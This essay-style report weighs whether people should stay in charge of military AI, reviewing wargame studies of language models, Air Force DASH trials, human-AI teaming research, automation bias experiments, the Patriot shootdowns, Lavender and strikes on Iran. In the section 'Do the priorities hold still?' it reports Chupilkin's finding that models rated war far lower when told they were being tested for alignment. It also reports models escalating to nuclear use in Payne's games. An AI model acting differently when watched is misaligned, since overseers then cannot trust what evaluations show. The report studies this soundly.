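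The inference also depends on what the commander believed. If she thought her interceptors succeeded nine times in ten, her choice of the hospital over the backup shows only that she values the hospital at 1 or more. She may also have made a mistake. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, shows that many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them produce the same behaviour. A commander who skilfully protects a hospital acts exactly like one who wants it destroyed but always picks the worst way to destroy it. The second description is absurd because of what everyone already assumes about commanders. Her behaviour does not rule it out, and the paper proves that a preference for simple explanations does not either.

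People face the same problem when they interpret each other, and they handle it by assuming that others are much like themselves. Engineers can build similar assumptions into a program, or let it ask questions as a good staff officer would. So underdetermination makes the method risky but not hopeless. A larger limitation is that even a perfect inference recovers only what somebody already wanted, so a machine could serve the commander's priorities faithfully without being able to tell whether they were right.

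### Language models in simulated crises

Language models go further and will rank objectives on request and defend the ranking in fluent prose. The claim that only humans can decide which objectives matter would already be false if it meant that machines cannot produce such rankings. Researchers have begun to test how the models weigh competing aims in war, but in most of these tests a person supplied the main objective.

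The best-known recent test is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly picked one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent, which is close to the average for individual players in Payne's breakdown (86 per cent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2). No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

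Payne's prompts, not the models, determined what the crises were about and what was at stake, and some pushed hard towards force. In one scenario, the briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would end the nation's independence, so "all options must be considered". The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further.

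Payne did not specify how much nuclear risk to accept for a given stake, and the models differed widely on this. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One of them described its objective as preserving credibility with allies while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities within 16 turns. The goals came largely from the briefing, which listed credibility, avoiding war and alliance cohesion among one leader's concerns. The models determined how to weigh those goals against each other, which is what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

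How GPT-5.2 traded one objective against another changed with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had taught the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, though he acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify this. The games with deadlines also had different stakes, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. The results are consistent with that, but also with the models simply believing alarming briefings, and Payne did not give the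 same briefings to human players for comparison.

A smaller experiment tested the change most relevant to Ryseff's claim, giving an AI player an explicit objective. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which the AI players at first set their own agendas. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers then gave Red the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear.

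The models were more restrained when they chose their own objectives than when they pursued one set by a human. If that pattern held up, it would count against the view that people should set objectives because machines cannot be trusted to. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they cannot tell whether the objective, the free-form moves or the models' own dispositions explain the difference from Payne's results. Restraint is also not always good judgment, since a state that always finds a way out of a conflict may give up something worth defending.

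### Do the priorities hold still?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, ran a much larger test of how models weigh the costs and benefits of war. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a national leader and rated their willingness to launch a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five forecasts, each either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with one sentence added at the start, stating that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

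Without the sentence, the average rating was 20.7, and the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the average fell to 7.3, and civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. After Chupilkin adjusted for the lower scores, the weight on success had dropped by about a third and the weight on domestic support by about half, while the weight on civilian victims had barely changed. This suggests that the models mostly gave less weight to the considerations in favour of war, and had not clearly become more sensitive to civilian deaths.

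People also answer differently when they know that someone is checking their morals, and Chupilkin had no human group for comparison. Still, a minister who learned that her adviser's priorities depended on one sentence about testing would want to know which priorities she was getting. The war aim was fixed, and so vague that it is hard to see how anyone could weigh it. Its only description in the prompt was that the war was meant to force "a change in the other government's policy". A careful human adviser would have asked which policy. The models could reply only with a number, so the experiment could not show whether any of them would have asked.

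Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. In each, the model was assigned a state to advise and recommended a course of action from a fixed list. In questions about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, far less often than in Payne's games, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

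Part of that variation comes from a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's output. Lowering it would give the same answer more often, but the answer would be no better grounded. Jensen and colleagues also found signs of something closer to inference about a community's own values. In a follow-up sample that let models write their own recommendations, a quarter of the responses on China's behalf cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. When the two listed options for arms control seemed too crude, the models often rejected both and proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Neither behaviour fits a system that can only maximise a score somebody else wrote.

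### Comparisons with people

Few of these studies include human players, and those that do mostly measure how often the models agree with them. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises, on Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each player was assigned a country or organisation, which determined most of the interests they had to pursue. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Since each menu had three to six options, random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so agreement in the second round was little better than chance. However, the students were not experts, and nobody established that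 their choices were good.

In the main comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and had 48 teams of them advise a US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The oldest and weakest model matched the experts best, which suggests that agreement with experts is a poor measure of judgment.

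The president in the exercise gave the teams three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation with China. When Lamparth and colleagues removed these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels less often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Those models could produce a plausible discussion among advisers, but the advisers' values had little effect on what they recommended. Later models are far more capable, and nobody appears to have compared the current generation with experts in the same way.

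Even a good result in a wargame would leave doubt about how a model would perform in real planning. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe for planning or crisis response. He lists a lack of strategic imagination among those failures, and a game with preset actions would do little to reveal it. So there is little evidence on whether models can judge which objectives matter, and Ryseff's argument depends on that question. Most of the studies gave the models an aim and measured how they pursued it or what they would sacrifice for it. Only League and Dawson let the models set the agenda, and this happened a few times.

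### Matching judgment and having the standing to decide

Suppose a future model did pass, weighing civilian deaths the same way regardless of who is watching, asking what a war is for, and agreeing with a panel of experienced statesmen more often than they agree with one another. That would refute the claim that only humans can judge which objectives matter, at least in any sense an experiment can measure. Smith could still reply that the model was only reckoning very well and did not care about the outcome, but a government seeking good advice would have less and less reason to mind.

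Even if a model could judge well which objectives matter, it would not follow that the model may choose them. A polling firm might forecast a referendum on entering a war to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the country would still hold the vote, because a forecast does not commit the voters to the result. An elected minister outranks a general with better judgment because she holds an office that the country can take away from her. If a legislature gave a machine the right to set war aims, the machine's authority would come from that law, however good its judgment was.

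## Do human-led teams perform better?

An army could also keep people in charge because it might fight better that way. To test this, researchers need scores on the same task for people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Suppose people score 60, the machine 90 and the team 80. An army that measured only the people and the team would see that the machine helped, but would miss that the machine does better without people. To find out whether teams do better with people in charge, it would also need the score of a team in which the machine makes the final decision, which researchers have rarely measured.

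### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software companies and a team of military programmers spent two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then used the tools in simulated battles.

The April trial produced the clearest published result for a team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, describes how American and Canadian crews fought one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, which recommended actions within the rules of engagement. With the software, the team's average decision time fell seven-fold. The software made about as many errors as people did,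 but Henley gives no error rate for the team. The crews ran the unaided scenario first, so practice may explain part of the speed-up.

The task in DASH 2, held in July, was to choose the best available weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with about the same accuracy as people. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software, but most of the published figures are for the software.

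A crew could not check anywhere near 6,000 solutions an hour, or 100 a minute. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though its programmers could have raised that above 90 per cent with a single fix. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the software also ranked its options by commander's intent. A battle manager would therefore probably look only at the top few. The team's performance would then depend on how good those options were and whether the manager could spot a bad one, and the Air Force has not published figures on either.

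Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, was more cautious than the official release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he told reporters the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also expected later versions to take the weather into account, which would remove that reason for checking.

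In DASH 3, in September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action, for instance to protect a disabled navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best system took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent.

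The comparison favours the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, explained some of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The people forgot parts of them, while the company behind the winning system had converted every spreadsheet into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent is also the best score among several systems, while the 48 per cent reflects ordinary human performance, and the best crew may have done much better.

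The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account identifies the judges or indicates whether they knew which plans came from software. Neither gives a score for crews and software working together, although teaming was the point of the exercise. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Her description suggests that people improved those plans, but it doesn't show by how much.

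Trials in 2026 have not shown whether human-led teams perform better. In May, the Air Force chained three planning functions together, and one captain said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also served as "expert evaluators" of the tools they were using. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools in the July trial but gives no accuracy figures.

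People set the objectives in the trials. In DASH 3, the briefing documents included the commander's intent, and the Air Force decided what counted as a viable plan. In the July 2026 trial, veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. The organisers asked neither the crews nor the software whether the drifting ship was worth the aircraft needed to protect it. The trials therefore offer no evidence about who should choose an objective, though they offer some about who plans better once it is set.

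### People and AI together

Researchers outside the armed forces have measured all three scores many times. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing a team's performance with its members' under one set of conditions. The paper expresses each difference as a fraction of the typical spread in scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

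On average, teams beat people working alone by an effect size of 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. When people had to choose among fixed options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake, teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner, but when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, teams came out 0.19 ahead. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Choosing a weapon from a list is a choice among fixed options, while drafting a course of action is more like a creative task.

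Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, teams fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
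| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the machine. People who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments.

Ryseff's warning that a team can do worse than the AI alone therefore holds on average for the tasks researchers chose to study. In more than 95 per cent of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so nearly all the teams were human-led. The results do not show that machine-led teams would have done better, because researchers tested hardly any.

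Most of these experiments predate today's language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In a 2025 follow-up on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

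### When a human check helps

Suppose a program recommends strikes on 100 vehicles that it classifies as missile launchers. Ninety are launchers and ten are civilian trucks. A reviewer who blocks five of the strikes on trucks corrects five errors. If she also blocks nine strikes on launchers, the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86, but if she blocks only three, it rises to 92.

Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. For a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors, the table shows how many right answers she can change to wrong ones before the team does worse than the machine alone.

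| Machine's accuracy | Errors caught per 100 cases | Share of right answers she can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 21% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

In DASH 2, 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, so even a fairly careless reviewer would help. The best system in DASH 3 reached 97 per cent, so a reviewer would have to judge its sound plans correctly almost every time to improve on it. The crews scored 48 per cent on their own plans, but they might still check plans well, because writing a plan in 19 minutes under pressure is a different skill from noticing that someone else's plan ignores the cloud. To find out how well people check, the Air Force would have to score each plan before and after an officer changed it.

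A reviewer can meet even the strictest of these standards if she knows something the machine does not. An officer who has just heard by radio that a bridge has collapsed can reject every plan that uses it without losing any good ones. Ryseff has this kind of context in mind, and it is an advantage as long as the news reaches her before it reaches the software.

Accuracy may also be the wrong score, because a strike on a civilian truck lowers it exactly as much as a launcher that escapes. The reviewer who lowered the score to 86 prevented five strikes on trucks but let nine launchers go. Her check was worth having if hitting a truck is more than 1.8 times as bad as missing a launcher, and most commanders would surely put the ratio higher. So even deciding whether people improve performance requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

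### What happened to the chess teams

Chess is the usual example of people and machines achieving more together than apart. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, organised a match the following year in which he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer's help. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers on both sides, they drew 3–3, because the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

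In 2005, an online chess tournament let people enter with any mixture of players and programs. Teams of people and computers beat the strongest computers playing alone, including Hydra, a machine built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs running three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their success to how well they directed the programs, making them look more deeply at the positions that mattered. He concluded that a weak player with a good method could beat a strong player with a worse one.

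That advantage has largely gone. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any person that a grandmaster who overrules one in a fast game will usually choose a worse move. People may still contribute in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and consult any program, but nearly all top-level games end in draws. That makes it hard to tell whether they do, because a program that almost never errs will rarely lose, even to a better-directed one.

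As in the meta-analysis, people improved the chess teams' results while they were still better than the software at part of the task. People may keep this role for longer in war, which lacks the fixed rules, clear goal and endless practice games that chess programs learn from. A planning exercise with a fixed briefing and a known list of weapons falls between chess and war, so success there is a poor guide to how soon software could run a campaign.

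### Do explanations help?

The Pentagon has for years funded research on AI that explains its answers, to help people decide when to overrule it. Ryseff thinks this effort is misguided, because experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. He argues that people tend to believe others unless they notice signs of deception, which software does not give. He also argues that because an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, people who can't tell what the right answer is can't use it, and people who can tell don't need it.

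The best-known experiment on this supports him. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either partner alone, but explanations did not add to the gain and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations made no significant difference across their whole set of experiments.

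That average may combine two opposite effects. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants in the same 74 papers learned the correct answer after each case. Where people received explanations but no such feedback, teams scored 0.31 below the better partner. Where they received both, teams scored 0.30 above the better partner, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Only 24 effect sizes come from experiments with both, compared with 148 with explanations alone, and none of the experiments varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same. The result is still plausible, because people who see how each case turns out can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

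Ryseff's second reason also doesn't account for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes picked the wrong exit. When the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's route easy to trace, people followed fewer wrong answers. A weapons plan could also be easier to check than to write. A battle manager might need 16 minutes to write one, but if the software's plan listed a clear sky as a requirement for the weapon, she could check that against the weather report in seconds.

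In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. Ryseff would expect their confidence to rise even if the reasons were worthless. The Air Force has not reported whether battle managers also rejected more of the bad recommendations, which would show that the reasons helped.

### Practice and complementary skills

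Ryseff's first remedy is for the armed forces to put early versions of AI systems into exercises, so that soldiers can learn a system's strengths and weaknesses as they would a human teammate's. Most laboratory studies gave people little chance to do this. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. In three studies with detailed enough records, they found that people learned over time to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

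Practice probably helps, but it may not keep people dominant. If a system is usually right, people learn from experience to overrule it less. A crew that has trained well with very good software might end up approving nearly everything it suggests, and would then perform better while having less influence.

People also need to find out whether they were right. In an exercise they can do so within the hour, because the organisers know what was in the wood. In war, a commander who bombs the wood may never learn whether the vehicles were a reserve or decoys. The system may also change. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its team less accurate, if the new version fails in cases where users had learned to trust the old one. The companies in the DASH trials rewrote their tools while the crews were using them.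 That is a good way to improve software quickly, but soldiers would have to relearn its weaknesses after every major update.

Ryseff's second remedy is to train AI on what people miss. His example is software that detects roadside bombs. Developers will find it easiest to teach the software to recognise badly hidden bombs, which soldiers can already see. A detector that finds fewer bombs could help the team more if soldiers would have missed all the ones it finds.

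Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose soldiers on their own find 70 of every 100 bombs. One detector finds 80, but the soldiers would have found 68 of those anyway, so together they find 82. Another detector finds only 25, but all of them are among the 30 that the soldiers miss, so together they find 95. An army that tested the detectors without soldiers would buy the first, even though the second would help its soldiers find more bombs. Tests would also have to count false alarms, since a crew would soon switch off a detector that stopped the convoy every hundred metres.

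Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained programs to classify galaxies and detect cancer in tissue images. Each program could pass cases to a person, and was rewarded for the accuracy of the human-machine team rather than its own. The resulting teams did better than people or machines alone. But the researchers used answers that people had already given, and people may behave differently once they know that a machine is sharing the work.

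Another way to use complementary skills is to divide the task in advance, so that people and machines do not both judge every case. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis did this. Their average gain was 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out chance. MASAI, a much larger trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk, and most scans went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. The trial shows that a well-designed team can beat the human system it replaces, but it cannot show that the radiologists were still needed, because it did not test the software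 alone.

Unlike tumours in a screening programme, bomb-makers study the detector, and once they notice which devices it finds, they will start to build the kind it misses. An army that wanted its AI to cover what soldiers miss would have to keep measuring what the soldiers miss, and retrain both the soldiers and the AI as that changed.

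## When a person must approve, who is deciding?

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Approval gives that person the power to overrule the machine, which is part of what makes a partner dominant. But she can have that power without being able to use it. Suppose an officer approves all 100 strikes that a program recommends in a day, and every target really is an enemy missile launcher. She may have checked each one and found nothing wrong, or she may have pressed the button 100 times without looking. The records would be the same in both cases, and only a bad recommendation, such as a strike on a bus, would show whether she was checking.

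### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Either tendency can cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

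Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more. In most of these, after participants answered, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

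People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They changed it 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who may know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise where it fails.

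These rates count every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Participants behaved roughly as sensible people would, since those who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

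### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description hardly affected the civilians.

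Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four cases out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed has not rejected its advice. The finding about wrong advice is more secure, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training explains it.

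*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a working military system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison also doesn't show whether participants checked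 either source enough. They could have trusted software less than intelligence officers and still trusted both too much.

Officers may ignore AI when they can see the target themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels imitating those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The trainees had been warned that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to rely on their own eyes.

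*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports much worse results. In its two experiments, random advice from a robot cut accuracy by about 20 per cent. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as friend or foe, then had to classify one of them with the mark removed. They had only their memory to rely on when judging the robot's advice. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that a reviewer's resistance to bad advice depends heavily on whether she has something to check it against.

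In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the West Point experiment, people also had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer working through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, so these experiments may underestimate how easily she would accept it.

A machine can influence a reviewer's values as well as her beliefs about the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer after this advice, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those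 30 changed again.

Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked twice. But the question was about what lives are worth, a judgment Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to people. If a system recommends both a strike and a way of weighing the deaths the strike would cause, an officer who approves the strike may be applying the system's values.

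### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units made matters worse by routinely relying on the system's automated settings.

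The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and that the battery had received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

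The crew had formal authority to hold fire. But the people who wrote the software's criteria for identifying a missile, and those who trained crews to trust it, had already made much of the decision. In the second accident, it is unclear whether anyone chose to fire. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, the launchers fired as soon as they were ready.

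People who have studied the accidents disagree more about how serious the underlying problem was than about the facts. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the army had encouraged uncritical trust in automation and had never trained crews well enough to supervise it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in 2005 that the Patriot had performed well overall. It acknowledged that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended giving crews more involvement and control.

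### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers alleged that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, they also alleged that the army knew the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims.

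One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. The passage reproduced by Longreads (2024) also alleges that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone, and that they often served only as a "rubber stamp".

If a list of 37,000 people were 90 per cent accurate, it would include 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Checking that each target was male would remove any women the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker whose movements and phone calls resembled a militant's. On this account, the officer could overrule the machine but had almost no information that would give him a reason to.

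IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. In a statement to the Guardian, the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, likewise maintains that the military has procedures that promote critical use of such systems.

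Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule can require independent examination while an officer with dozens of names to clear skips it. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders who set that level were leading, rather than the officers who approved targets. A commander who lowers the required score from 90 to 80 adds thousands of names to the list at once, and accepts more mistakes in order to include more militants. Goldfarb and Lindsay would recognise this as judgment in advance. An officer who later spent an hour on each name could correct individual errors but would not change the commander's choice.

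### The war with Iran

The United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Maven Smart System helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. The system grew out of Project Maven and combines intelligence from many sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and Vision of Humanity, citing US Central Command, gives a figure of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April.

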